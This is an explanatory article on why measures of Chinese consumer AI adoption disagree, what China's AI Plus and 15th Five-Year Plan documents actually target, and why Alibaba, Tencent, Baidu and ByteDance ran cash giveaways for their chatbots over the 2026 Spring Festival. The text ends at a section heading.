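# China's consumer AI adoption gap and the government goals behind the 2026 Spring Festival giveaways

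## The claim made in February 2026 and the terms it uses

In the weeks around the Lunar New Year, or Spring Festival, in mid-February 2026, China's largest internet companies gave cash, vouchers and prizes to people who tried their AI apps. The apps use generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Most are chatbots, which reply to typed or spoken requests. The share of the population already using such software was uncertain, with published estimates for the end of 2025 ranging from about a sixth to more than two fifths.

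Savannah Billman, a staff writer at The Wire China (2026), an online magazine about Chinese business, based a sceptical account of the giveaways on the low estimate. Billman wrote that Alibaba, Tencent and their rivals were running huge marketing campaigns in a country where a significantly smaller share of people use AI than in the United States and other major markets. Billman concluded that Chinese AI has a long way to go before it meets the government's hopes. In its October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national development plan for 2026 to 2030, the Communist Party's Central Committee had called for more use of AI in industry, culture, public health and social governance.

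Billman argues that the problem "has less to do with supply than demand". Chinese companies already make plenty of competitive AI tools in Chinese and for Chinese users, Billman says, but ordinary consumers need a push, in the form of cash, to use them. As evidence that the supply is good, Billman cites downloads from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. By mid-2025, developers were downloading more models from China than from any other country.

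If the low adoption rate (the share of a stated population that used AI within a stated period) is wrong, there may be no weak demand to explain. The Hugging Face downloads come from developers all over the world, so they are decent evidence that the models are good but almost no evidence about whether a shopkeeper in Henan wants a chatbot. The low rate is also less closely tied to the government's hopes than it seems. According to Billman's description of its text, the Central Committee wanted more AI in whole fields of national life. Billman cites no target for the number of people using chatbots, so there is no benchmark for measuring how far short the country has fallen.

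Billman also reports that the United States holds three quarters of the world's computing capacity for AI, and that China's lack of hardware is a major challenge to the industry's growth. This supply problem needn't contradict the point about demand, since Billman treats hardware as a limit on future growth, not as a reason for low use so far. But it does limit the claim "demand, more than supply" to the consumer market of early 2026.

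Billman mentions "various metrics" that show a low adoption rate in China but gives one number, Microsoft's estimate that 16.3% of people in China used a generative AI product in 2025. Billman also says that China's top AI models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones, but this compares products rather than adoption rates in the two countries. ChatGPT has users across much of the world, so it could have far more users than any Chinese chatbot even if Americans and Chinese used AI at the same rate.

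The 16.3% comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and covers only the second half of 2025; the figure for the first half was 15.4%. For the second half, Microsoft put the United States at 28.3%, South Korea at 30.7% and Japan at 19.1%, which fits Billman's account. But it also put Brazil at 17.1%, India at 15.7% and Indonesia at 12.7%, and its world average was 16.3%, the same as China's. On these figures, China trails rich countries and ranks in the middle of the others. Billman's phrase "other major markets" is therefore too broad, although the article later narrows the comparison to "other developed markets", which is about right.

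### The companies and their apps

Five companies matter most to the story. Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter about China, went through the holiday campaigns of the first four listed here.

- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, makes Doubao. It launched in August 2023, became China's most popular chatbot within a year and had about 170 million monthly users by late 2025.
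- Alibaba, the online shopping group, makes Qwen. The name covers both a family of AI models and the chatbot app that runs on them.
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, makes Yuanbao, which people can add to a group chat as if it were another member.
- Baidu, the operator of China's dominant search engine, makes Ernie and has built it into the search website and app.
- DeepSeek, a much smaller company, surprised the industry in January 2025 with a model that could compete with the best American ones. Its chatbot is free.

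The Wire China warns that these companies' users are hard to count, partly because Alibaba and DeepSeek publish many of their models openly, so anyone can download one, alter it and run it on their own machines. If a hospital builds an appointment assistant this way with DeepSeek's model, its patients use DeepSeek's AI without opening DeepSeek's app, and DeepSeek has no record of them.

The other habit is embedding, which means putting AI features inside a product that people already use for something else, as Google has done with its Gemini models across its own services. Billman worries that nobody can tell whether people went looking for the AI, so the companies' totals may be inflated. Baidu, for example, reported 202 million monthly active users for Ernie (the number of accounts or devices that open an app at least once in a month). Pekingnology points out that these are people who clicked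 the Ernie button inside Baidu's search engine, which has more than 700 million monthly users. The total presumably includes both daily users and people who clicked once.

Billman doesn't say what the warnings imply for the 16.3%. Any count of visits to chatbots will miss users of open models. Embedding AI in other apps can inflate the totals that companies announce, but Microsoft doesn't use those totals. It starts from visits to a fixed list of AI tools, so it would tend to miss people who use AI only inside a shopping app. Both problems therefore suggest that 16.3% is too low, though not by how much. They also apply to some extent in the United States, where plenty of people use Gemini only inside another Google product, so the gap between the two countries could be real even if both figures are wrong.

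### How an adoption rate depends on its definition

An adoption rate depends on who counts as a user, over what period, and as a share of which population. Headlines usually omit all three, though these choices can affect the rate more than people's actual behavior does.

Take an invented country of 1,000 people, of whom 800 are online. Over six months, 360 of them use generative AI in some form. For 120 of these it is only ever a feature inside a search engine or a shopping app. The other 240 open a chatbot at least once, and 150 of those did so in the last month. Here are four ways to report this, with one choice changed at each step:

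| Who counts as a user | Period | Share of whom | Count | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who used any AI feature | Six months | Internet users | 360 of 800 | 45% |
| Anyone who used any AI feature | Six months | Everyone | 360 of 1,000 | 36% |
| Anyone who opened a chatbot | Six months | Everyone | 240 of 1,000 | 24% |
| Anyone who opened a chatbot | Last month | Everyone | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |

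All four rates are correct, and people in the country behave the same way in every row. A reporter who used the 45% rate for this country and the 15% rate for an identical neighbour would report a threefold gap that doesn't exist.

China's actual figures also depend on how "user" is defined. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the state body that publishes the country's internet statistics, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8% of the population. Cao (2026), in *Students, SMEs fuel surge in AI usage*, reported the number of users by purpose: 457 million people used AI to answer questions, 288 million to generate images and videos, and 184 million as a personal assistant. Counting only those who used AI as a personal assistant would give about 13% of the population, which is lower than Microsoft's figure.

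Microsoft's figure also depends on which products it tracks. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) lists all 19. They include Ernie, DeepSeek and Qwen (under its full name, Tongyi Qianwen), but not Doubao or Yuanbao. Microsoft counts someone as a user after a single visit to any of the 19 during the period, so its low figure for China isn't the result of requiring frequent use.

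A shorter period can lower or raise the measured rate. In the invented country it lowers the rate, because fewer people have had time to use a chatbot even once. When use is growing fast, it can raise the rate, because it leaves out the early months when hardly anyone had started. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Microsoft's method, puts China at 15.4% on data going back to late 2024. It also reports a three-month rolling average, which rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released its model in January 2025. A reader could fairly quote either 15.4% or 20%.

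The choice of population affects the adoption rates less than one might expect. Misra and colleagues divide by people aged 15 to 64. When they divide by the population with internet access, China's rate rises from 15.4% to 16.69%. CNNIC divides by the whole population, including children and the elderly. *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, gives CNNIC's total for internet users. Dividing by that total raises CNNIC's rate from 42.8% to about 53.5%.

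Sources disagree even on how many people in China are online. The Wire China reports that over 90% of the population uses the internet, and the two rates that Misra and colleagues give for China imply about 92%, but CNNIC's figure is 80.1%. The gap does little to weaken Billman's argument, since China is highly connected on either figure, though it shows how much respectable sources can differ on a question much simpler than who uses AI.

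### 16.3% or 42.8%

For late 2025, Microsoft put China's adoption rate at 16.3% and CNNIC put it at 42.8%. CNNIC calls this the "penetration rate", which in Chinese official usage means the share of a population, or of a class of devices or applications, that a technology has reached.

The difference is larger when counted in people than in percentages. Misra and colleagues equate their 20% with an estimated 195 million users or slightly more, which implies a working-age population of roughly 975 million. On that base, 16.3% is about 160 million people, and CNNIC's 602 million is nearly four times as many. CNNIC's figure includes some people younger than 15 or older than 64, whom Microsoft excludes, but they would have to make up most of CNNIC's users to account for the gap of more than 400 million.

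Billman's claim is about a gap between countries, so testing it requires figures that measure both countries the same way. Setting CNNIC's 42.8% for China beside Microsoft's 28.3% for the United States would put China comfortably ahead, but the two figures come from different measures. Microsoft's measure is at least meant to be consistent across countries. *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) counts people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the period, and it applies that definition everywhere, though it adds that "no single metric is perfect, and this one is no exception". CNNIC's count covers only China, so it can show that Microsoft's figure for China is too low, but not that China is ahead of any other country.

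With figures this far apart, journalists have described the same country in opposite ways. The Star's *Tech giants in massive Spring Festival push* (2026), published in Malaysia in the same month as Billman's article, presented the campaigns as a way China might gain an early lead in consumer AI, one that American companies might find hard to copy. By May, Fortune (2026) was reporting that Chinese people and businesses had "rapidly embraced the technology".

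The newer figures have not brought the two sources any closer. Microsoft (2026) put China's rate at 16.4% for January to March 2026, the quarter of the giveaways. That was up only a tenth of a percentage point, while the United States rose three points to 31.3%. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reported in September that CNNIC's next count put the penetration rate above 50% by the end of June. On CNNIC's figures, China gained about 100 million users in the six months that included the holiday.

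## What the party and the government asked for

In the months around the holiday campaigns, China's leaders issued three documents on spreading the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, the national cabinet, published its opinions on AI Plus, a government programme to spread AI through the economy and society. In October the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted the recommendations that Billman cites. In March 2026 the National People's Congress, the legislature, approved the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan.

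The October recommendations contain no figure for AI use. In the August opinions, the State Council calls for the penetration rate of smart devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as placing an order, as well as answering questions. These targets are not directly comparable with Microsoft's 16.3%, and none of the three documents sets a target for the share of people who use a chatbot.

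### The AI Plus opinions of August 2025

The State Council (2025) addressed its opinions to every provincial government and to its own ministries and agencies. Such opinions set goals for lower levels of government and rank below laws and regulations. This one imposes no quota on companies, and the wording about them is usually "encourage" or "support", so Alibaba breaks no rule if too few people use Qwen. Provincial governors can't ignore the opinions, though, and will probably respond with local plans.

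The opinions cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. In industry, the State Council wants AI used at every stage from design and testing to production and operation, on farms as well as in factories. It also wants wide use of smart devices and agents in services such as finance, law and logistics. For public services, it lists virtual teachers, health assistants, help with diagnosis, care for the elderly, and government offices that use AI to work out what residents need and handle paperwork. It comes close to asking for mass use when it calls for AI products and services to reach rural areas faster and encourages everyone to learn AI skills, but it sets no numerical target for either.

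The passage on consumption bears most directly on chatbots. The State Council wants more apps for efficiency and companionship, and it supports "new service entry points such as intelligent assistants". An entry point here is the app that people open first when they want to buy, book or look something up. A company that spent heavily to put its assistant on people's phones could therefore fairly say that it was doing what the State Council wanted. But the State Council didn't specify how many people should use these assistants, so the company had no target to measure its progress against.

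Consumption here also means spending. Much of the passage is about connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. Using a free AI app adds almost nothing to household spending, while a new phone can add thousands of yuan. An official who had to show progress under this heading would probably rather report phone sales than the use of free apps.

Most of the support that the State Council promises goes to the supply side, through data, computing power, open-source software, training and finance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, an analyst's brief on the opinions, highlights the emphasis on state capital, alongside long-term private investment. The main support for demand is government purchasing, which does little to interest households in chatbots. If Billman is right that Chinese AI lacks willing consumers more than good products, AI Plus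 mostly addresses the supply of good products, and the companies had to fund the push themselves.

The 70% and 90% figures come near the start, among the general aims. In the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the State Council expects the "penetration rate of new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" to exceed 70% by 2027. A "terminal" is a device that people use to reach a network, such as a phone. For 2030, the translation gives an "adoption rate" above 90%. The aim for 2035, which has no percentage, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

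The English translation switches from "penetration" to "adoption", but the Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), uses 普及率 (*pujilü*) both times, so the two figures are for the same measure. The translation also omits "applications such as" from 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率, literally the penetration rate of "applications such as new-generation smart terminals and agents". This makes the list look complete, when the State Council left it open.

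### The October 2025 recommendations

The Central Committee, the party's governing body of about 200 full members, adopted its recommendations on October 23, 2025. They set out what the government should put in the next five-year plan, so they carry great political weight with the plan's drafters but have no direct legal force for anyone else. The AI Plus passage in *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025) is only a few sentences long. Besides the four fields that Billman lists, the committee wants AI to change how scientists do research and China to strive for an edge in the industrial application of AI.

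Billman's list is accurate except that "public health" is too narrow for what the committee calls "public wellbeing initiatives". Public wellbeing in Chinese policy includes jobs, schooling and social security as well as medicine.

The passage contains no adoption rate and doesn't mention chatbots. The same is true of the committee's main objectives for the five years and its proposals for boosting consumption, which recommend applying "new technologies" to the sale of goods but don't name AI. The missing rate doesn't mean much, because the main objectives include no percentages at all, even for economic growth, which the committee wants to keep "within an appropriate range". Recommendations of this kind give a general direction for the plan, which then sets the figures.

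The committee also wants "AI empowerment in all sectors on all fronts". A county hospital that starts using AI to read scans is doing exactly what the committee asked, but it adds no one to Microsoft's count. Chatbot use could therefore rise or stay flat regardless of how quickly hospitals, courts and steel mills adopt AI. A defender of Billman could fairly reply that the spirit of the text implies wider public use, since it's hard to imagine AI in all sectors of a country where five people in six never use the technology.

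The committee also made two requests that made the holiday giveaways awkward. Immediately after the AI passage, it called for "sound regulation of the platform economy", meaning companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and a few pages later it asked officials to deal with "rat race competition". This is the official English term for what the Chinese call involution, in which rivals cut prices or raise spending without lasting gain. The planning agency had taken the same position on AI in August. Zhu reported in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap for Rolling Out National AI+ Action* that the agency's measures for carrying out AI Plus were also meant to prevent "disorderly competition". So when companies paid people to try their apps in February, they served one of the party's goals but worked against another, and the market regulator told them to control their promotions.

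### The plan outline of March 2026

The outline has more authority than either of the earlier documents. The government wrote it to follow the Central Committee's recommendations and submitted the draft to the legislature on March 5, 2026. It governs public spending and the work of every ministry until 2030, and officials must report to the legislature on its progress. If China had a national target for consumer AI use, it would naturally appear in the outline.

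EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a technical-assistance project on Chinese legal reform, lists 20 headline indicators. Eight of them, covering schooling, the environment, grain and energy, are binding, which means that the government assigns responsibility for them to particular regions and departments. The other 12, including economic growth, are "anticipatory", which means that the government expects to reach them and has a duty to create the conditions for that.

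None of the 20 indicators measures AI use. The closest is the core digital industries' share of GDP, which should rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030. This anticipatory indicator measures what those industries produce, such as software sold to a bank, so a pensioner's conversations with a free chatbot don't count towards it.

The chapters on AI repeat much of AI Plus in shorter form. The planners want AI in power grids, crop breeding and local clinics, and want government departments to use large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner". For consumers they promise apps for efficiency and companionship, new AI phones, computers and robots, and "AI experience centers" where people can presumably try them. The chapter on consumption adds standards to make smart home devices work together and action plans to upgrade digital consumption. The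 planners also repeat the State Council's wish for wide use of smart devices and agents in the service sector, but these passages leave out the 70% and 90% targets.

Unlike the October recommendations, the outline sets many numerical targets. It calls for 500,000 base stations for an upgraded form of 5G and about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2030. The planners therefore chose to leave out a figure for AI use, though they don't explain why. They may have thought the measure too vague for a plan they have to report on. The 90% figure still stands, since the outline calls for full implementation of AI Plus and at least one large city has continued to use the figure.

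Other documents have taken the same approach. The government's annual work report, submitted to the legislature on the same day as the draft outline, called for faster application of smart devices and agents, and Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) mentions no rate in its summary. Goals for factories are more exact and include numbers that officials can check. In *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, a ministerial document from December 2025 translated by CSET, the ministries plan to choose 1,000 benchmark enterprises and want three to five general-purpose AI models to be deeply applied in manufacturing. In May 2026 the planning agency's spokesperson took questions on AI along with infrastructure, robots and loans for new equipment, according to Xu (2026), in *NDRC*, so the emphasis on industry seems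 to have lasted.

### What the 70% would count

The State Council's target of 70% by 2027 can't be meaningfully compared with Microsoft's figure of 16.3% or CNNIC's 42.8%. Microsoft and CNNIC count people, while the State Council's wording points to devices and software, so the differences of about 54 and 27 points don't measure how far China is from the target.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, each has one phone. In the past year 250 of them bought a new phone, and 200 of the new phones count as AI phones. None of the older ones do. AI phones are then 80% of the phones sold in the year and 20% of the phones in use. The town has passed the 2027 figure if its statisticians count sales, but has barely started towards it if they count phones in use. 400 of the adults use a chatbot, mostly on old phones, because the AI model runs on the company's computers and the phone only displays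 the answer. This 40% chatbot rate doesn't show whether the town has met the 2027 figure. If everyone bought an AI phone tomorrow and gave up chatbots, the penetration rate would be 100% on both measures and the chatbot rate would be zero.

A penetration rate is easiest to define for phones. The State Council's list of new-generation devices also includes cars, robots and watches, and it isn't clear how to combine these into one percentage. A rate for agents is even harder to define because they're software. It could be the share of people who have used an agent, companies that run one, or apps that contain one.

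The State Council might have meant the share of people who use any new AI product, since the Chinese wording refers to "applications such as" devices and agents. SESEC, a European office that follows standards policy in China, summarizes the goal in similar terms, as "over 70% adoption of next-generation AI applications". On this reading, the comparison would be less absurd, because chatbot users would be part of the total. But counting only them would still give too low a figure. The total would also include people who use a connected car or a smart speaker but have never used a chatbot such as Doubao, so China could in principle reach 70% without adding any chatbot users.

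The government also had a statistic that counted people. In May 2025, three months before the AI Plus opinions, the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) put the number of generative AI users at the end of 2024 at about 250 million, or about 18% of the population. The State Council could have set a goal of 50% or 70% on this measure, and anyone could have checked it against the next official count. It set a goal for devices and agents instead, which is fairly strong evidence that the 70% wasn't meant to describe the share of people using chatbots.

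No official seems to have explained publicly how to calculate the rate. Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre under the planning agency, discussed the 2027 aims at a press briefing three days after the opinions came out. Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025) reports that he called the next one to two years a "critical window" for putting AI to use and urged the whole of society to mobilize resources, but neither remark explains the calculation.

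The best evidence on measurement comes from Chongqing, a southwestern municipality of more than 30 million people. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), a five-year AI plan from the end of July, has a table of 13 indicators. One is the penetration rate of new-generation AI terminals, agents and similar applications, worded almost the same as the national goal. The target for 2030 is 90%, but the table has only a dash for the 2025 level.

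Chongqing had 2025 figures for most of the other indicators, down to its 15 leading AI scientists and engineers and its four secure data-sharing platforms. It also says it will set up a system for monitoring key AI indicators, in line with national arrangements. The city may have a figure that it chose not to publish, but more likely nobody had worked one out, nearly a year after the State Council published the goal.

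### Whether the figures bind anyone

Commentators disagree about how firm the 70% and 90% rates are, and much of the disagreement is in their choice of verb. CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025), from the state broadcaster's international channel, says the roadmap "stipulates" the rates, but it leaves out agents and applies the rates to smart terminals alone. SESEC calls them phased goals. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), which the central government posted on its English website, says only that the rate is "expected" to pass the 2027 figure. China Electronics News (2025), a Chinese trade newspaper for the electronics industry, uses the softest wording, introducing the 70% with 乐观估计 ("on an optimistic estimate"). It gives connected cars, AI phones and smart homes as examples of the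 devices.

The grammar of the Chinese original doesn't settle whether the figure is a requirement or a forecast. The text says that the rate exceeds 70% by 2027, with no word for "must" or "is expected to", so each translator has to add one. How officials used the figure is better evidence.

Chongqing's behaviour at first supports the firm reading. In December 2025 the Chongqing Municipal People's Government issued *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), an action plan to carry out the State Council's opinions. The government promised a rate above 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national goal, and above 80% by 2027. Local leaders in China compete for their superiors' approval, and a number from the State Council gives them something to compete on. Even a figure with no legal force can therefore lead to a lot of spending.

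But a city can easily set a higher target when nobody can measure it. Chongqing promised to pass 70% by 2026, and seven months later it hadn't published a baseline figure. The July plan also marks the 90% as anticipatory, the weaker of the national outline's two classes of indicator, and a note under the table says the indicators serve only to guide direction and inform policy. The city's targets for things it can build are more definite. By 2030 it wants 50 AI factories, 50 AI schools, 30 AI hospitals and 20 AI markets, all of which inspectors could count.

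The figures are best understood as a signal to officials and companies that the leadership wants AI in most new devices and a great many services within a few years, and that money and approval will follow. Companies read official language closely. Ma (2026), in *Smart economy gateway to immense potential*, reports that industry insiders and foreign investors saw a significant shift in the March work report merely because it introduced the goal of creating new forms of "smart economy". Li (2026), in *China's digital push accelerates*, notes that the work report also mentioned agents for the first time. By July, Han Xia, a senior official at the industry ministry, said the agent industry was entering "a strategic window for large-scale application". An executive at Alibaba or Tencent who wanted a political argument for a costly campaign had plenty of official statements to quote, even though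 no document set a user target for the company.

Only two of the 13 indicators in Chongqing's plan are binding, and both are about content, not the use of AI. Illegal information may make up no more than 5% of the data used to train AI models, and at least 90% of what the models generate must pass inspection. The city had no 2025 figures for these two indicators either.

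## What the companies offered over the holiday, and why

Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba announced holiday budgets totaling 4.5 billion yuan (about $650 million) for their AI apps. ByteDance also ran a campaign around the state broadcaster's New Year gala. News reports often call the giveaways "subsidies", meaning discounts and prizes that the companies fund to win customers, not government grants.

Alibaba (2026) reported a free cash outflow of 17.3 billion yuan in the first three months of 2026, compared with an inflow of 3.7 billion a year earlier. It attributed the change mainly to its fast-delivery business, cloud infrastructure and "user acquisition of Qwen app". The part of the company that includes Qwen's consumer business lost 21.2 billion yuan on an adjusted basis, which Alibaba attributed to spending on AI models and the app. The holiday budget of 3 billion yuan accounts for only a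 small part of either figure. Alibaba had 521 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of March, so it could easily afford the holiday spending.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on a call that he expected to more than double investment in new AI products, "which we intend to fund from increasing earnings from our core businesses" (Yicai, *Tencent to Double AI Spending, President Says*, 2026). Tencent also said on the call that it had spent 18 billion yuan on Yuanbao and its Hunyuan AI models in 2025. Its marketing costs rose by 44% in the first quarter of 2026, to 11.3 billion yuan, and Longport, a trading platform, reports that most of the money went on promoting AI apps and new games.

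ByteDance is a private company and doesn't publish comparable accounts. All four companies may well benefit from the public support for computing power or research that AI Plus promised, but nobody seems to have reported that the state contributed to the prizes.

### The four campaigns

A red packet is a Lunar New Year cash gift, traditionally given in a red paper envelope. Chinese apps have given out digital red packets for years to attract users. Pekingnology described the rules of the four campaigns, and Caixin's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026) reported three of the budgets in yuan.

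| Company and app | Announced budget | Dates in 2026 | What people could get | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Ernie | 500 million yuan | 26 January to 12 March | Red packets | Use AI features such as photo search or video creation inside the Baidu app |
| Tencent, Yuanbao | 1 billion yuan | 1 to 17 February | Red packets of up to 10,000 yuan | Enter draws in Yuanbao, with extra entries for completing AI tasks |
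| Alibaba, Qwen | 3 billion yuan | From 6 February | Drink vouchers of 25 yuan, other free orders and red packets | Update the app and place orders inside the chat |
| ByteDance, Doubao | Unclear | 16 February, the night of the gala | Red packets of up to about 8,900 yuan, robots and other electronics | Log in to Doubao and enter prize draws |

Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the top apps spent over $1.1 billion (about 7.6 billion yuan) on holiday promotions. If Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba spent their full budgets, that leaves roughly 3 billion yuan for ByteDance and smaller apps. The Star's figure of "tens of billions of yuan" is far too high for the giveaways alone, though it may include other AI spending for the season.

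Tencent built its campaign around group chats. People could earn extra draws by asking Yuanbao to debunk health rumours that older relatives had forwarded, or to estimate the calories in a New Year feast. At least 16 people won the top prize on the first day, according to China Daily's *Tech giants jockey for super AI gateways in festival campaign* (2026).

ByteDance supplied AI software to translate lyrics and produce stage visuals for the state broadcaster's New Year's Eve gala. The gala is China's biggest annual broadcast, and in 2026 an average of about 325 million people were watching at any one time. Viewers used Doubao to make festival avatars and greeting videos, and entered prize draws. Alibaba sponsored four provincial galas, and Qwen played a part in one sketch, ordering takeaway food.

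Alibaba's offer was the broadest, covering holiday groceries, cinema tickets, flights and hotels as well as drinks. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen app launches $420 million Spring Festival campaign* (2026) calls it the company's largest Spring Festival campaign by spending.

### One cup of milk tea

The free drink is the clearest example of what Alibaba wanted people to learn. It had prepared for the offer on 15 January by connecting Qwen to its shopping, delivery, mapping, travel and payment services, as it set out in Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026). From 6 February, an order went like this:

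1. The customer updated the Qwen app and received a 25-yuan voucher, valid at more than 300,000 tea and coffee shops.
2. The customer asked for a drink in the chat, for example by typing "I want to order a milk tea".
3. Qwen suggested drinks from nearby shops. The customer picked one and told Qwen how they liked it.
4. If the customer used Alipay, Alibaba's payment service, Qwen already knew where they were and where to send the drink. The customer paid with one tap, without leaving the chat.
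5. The shop made the drink and a courier delivered it.

The voucher covered most or all of the price, and The Star reports that some customers paid as little as 0.01 yuan. Alibaba presumably paid the shop the rest, although the split isn't clear. Caixin's *Beijing Summons Tech Giants to Curb Cutthroat Competition* (2026) reports that in March, Beijing's market regulator criticised Alibaba's delivery service, Taobao Instant Commerce, for arbitrarily adding merchants to promotions and changing their prices. Shops may therefore have borne some of the cost, although the criticism wasn't specifically about Qwen.

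Qwen did fairly little as an agent here. It found the shops, filled in the details and set up the payment, while the customer chose the drink and approved the purchase. An ordinary delivery app can do the same with a few more taps. The order was useful to Alibaba mostly as practice for the customer, who learned that a chatbot could buy things and might later trust it to book a flight.

Customers could also earn vouchers by recruiting others. Each successful invitation gave both people a 25-yuan voucher, up to 21 vouchers, or 525 yuan, per person. By Alibaba's count, people placed 10 million drink orders in the first nine hours. If each order used a full voucher, the vouchers cost 250 million yuan, a twelfth of the budget.

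### The red packets that spread mobile payment

Tencent launched WeChat Pay, its mobile payment service, in August 2013. At the next Lunar New Year, it let WeChat users send one another digital red packets. *The red envelope war*, from the Swiss business school IMD, describes how users could split a sum among several people as a game. The packets gave people a reason to enter their bank details, which they had to do to send one or to withdraw the money they received (Chan and Segal, 2020, *Games, Memes, and Giveaways*).

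Over seven days, more than 8 million people opened WeChat Pay and linked a bank card, and users claimed about 40 million packets. Alipay gave out 200 million yuan over the same holiday. A year later, Tencent gave another 500 million yuan to viewers who shook their phones during the state broadcaster's gala.

On 26 January 2026, Tencent's chairman, Ma Huateng (Pony Ma), told staff that he hoped the Yuanbao giveaway would recreate the WeChat red packet moment of 2015 (Wu, 2026, *马化腾:希望元宝重现2015年微信红包时刻*). George Chen, an analyst at the Asia Group consultancy in Hong Kong, told NPR that "history is repeating". He credits the payment contest with making Chinese e-commerce grow so fast.

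The comparison makes the chatbot giveaways look more effective than they were, though. People who linked a bank card to WeChat Pay in 2014 could send and receive money for years without linking it again. Each new user also made the service more useful to everyone else, who had one more person to pay. Someone who orders tea through Qwen may already have had an Alipay account, and their friends gain nothing if they order again. Alibaba can only hope that the customer has formed a habit. Li Hao, a 19-year-old delivery driver interviewed by NPR, got his free tea through Qwen and went back to Doubao.

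Tencent's group chats come closer to the original, because an assistant that joins a family conversation may get the rest of the family to use it. But WeChat users already had group chats, and it was much easier to keep talking without Yuanbao than to withdraw a red packet without a bank card.

### Why the companies spent the money

Alibaba described its purpose in commercial terms. It told shareholders that connecting Qwen to its other services expands its reach and strengthens engagement across its platforms. On the March earnings call, finance chief Toby Xu said the company had the most comprehensive consumer ecosystem in China "that can monetize through AI". By the end of February, about 140 million people had made a first AI-driven purchase through Qwen. If Alibaba spent its whole budget, it paid about 21 yuan for each of them, a low price if even a modest share keep shopping this way.

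Many analysts saw the giveaways as a contest to become the entry point, the app that people open first. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution think tank, told NPR that Alibaba sees its AI model as the starting point for almost everything else people do online. Asia Society's *China 5*, a weekly brief, called the holiday the most valuable window for companies to "lock in default AI entry points", since hundreds of millions of people spend long hours on their phones. DeepSeek's surprise success a year earlier had also shown that a holiday could change which companies led the competition.

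Companies also have reason to defend the entry points they already control. Chen Jianguang, a partner at the accounting firm EY, told China Daily that agents on phones could make traditional apps "gradually fade into the background". If a shopper asks Doubao for running shoes instead of opening Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, ByteDance could decide which shops appear and might favour the ones on Douyin. Alibaba would have the same products and couriers but would no longer control what the shopper sees. It had good reason to fear this because Doubao was well ahead of Qwen before the holiday.

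The defensive motive is less obvious at Tencent. Lau told investors in March that WeChat, games and payments were highly resilient to AI, and that chatbots compete largely with search engines. He also called it overly simplistic to treat chatbots as the only way of bringing AI to users. Executives have reason to reassure shareholders, but Tencent's behaviour fits what he said. It offered a third of Alibaba's sum, for an app that trailed Doubao and DeepSeek in weekly users, and it was also building agents into WeChat. Tencent probably wanted a chatbot of its own in case chatbots became important, without making its whole business depend on them.

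The evidence that any company acted to meet government goals is much weaker. Alibaba's explanation of the Qwen campaign to shareholders gives no policy reason. Companies have reason to stress profit when they address investors, and an official could have encouraged them in private, so the omission doesn't rule out a policy motive. But companies were running holiday giveaways on this scale well before AI Plus. Seven platforms offered nearly 11 billion yuan in cash, coupons and shopping discounts for the 2021 holiday, and ten platforms offered about 6 billion for 2020, according to a news digest from Tongji University (2021). The companies had used giveaways for years to promote shopping, video and payment apps before using them to promote AI apps in 2026.

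State media praised the campaigns, but this is poor evidence that officials told companies to run them, since state media praise plenty of commercial successes that no official ordered. A Xinhua article in China Daily linked the contest to the government's drive to expand consumption and the industry's search for ways to make money, but didn't claim that the government had asked for the giveaways. In another China Daily article, carried by The Star, Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee under the industry ministry, warned that heavy subsidies could bring a temporary surge but didn't guarantee lasting changes in behaviour.

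The gala is the closest link to the state, because the government-owned broadcaster chose to show Doubao to a national audience. That choice certainly helped ByteDance, but it's hard to read as part of a plan for chatbots, since the gala had carried Tencent's payment promotion 11 years earlier and also had partnerships with four robot makers in 2026.

Company and government aims overlapped. According to Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026), the companies wanted to reach older people and smaller cities, where people have been slower to take up new technology. Tencent reported that 49% of participants in its giveaway came from third-tier cities or smaller places. The State Council had asked for AI products to reach rural areas faster, so Tencent could present this as a public service. But a company that already serves most young people in Shanghai would look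 for new customers in smaller towns anyway. Official enthusiasm probably made the campaigns easier to defend inside the companies but wasn't the reason for them.

### Overloaded shops and blocked links

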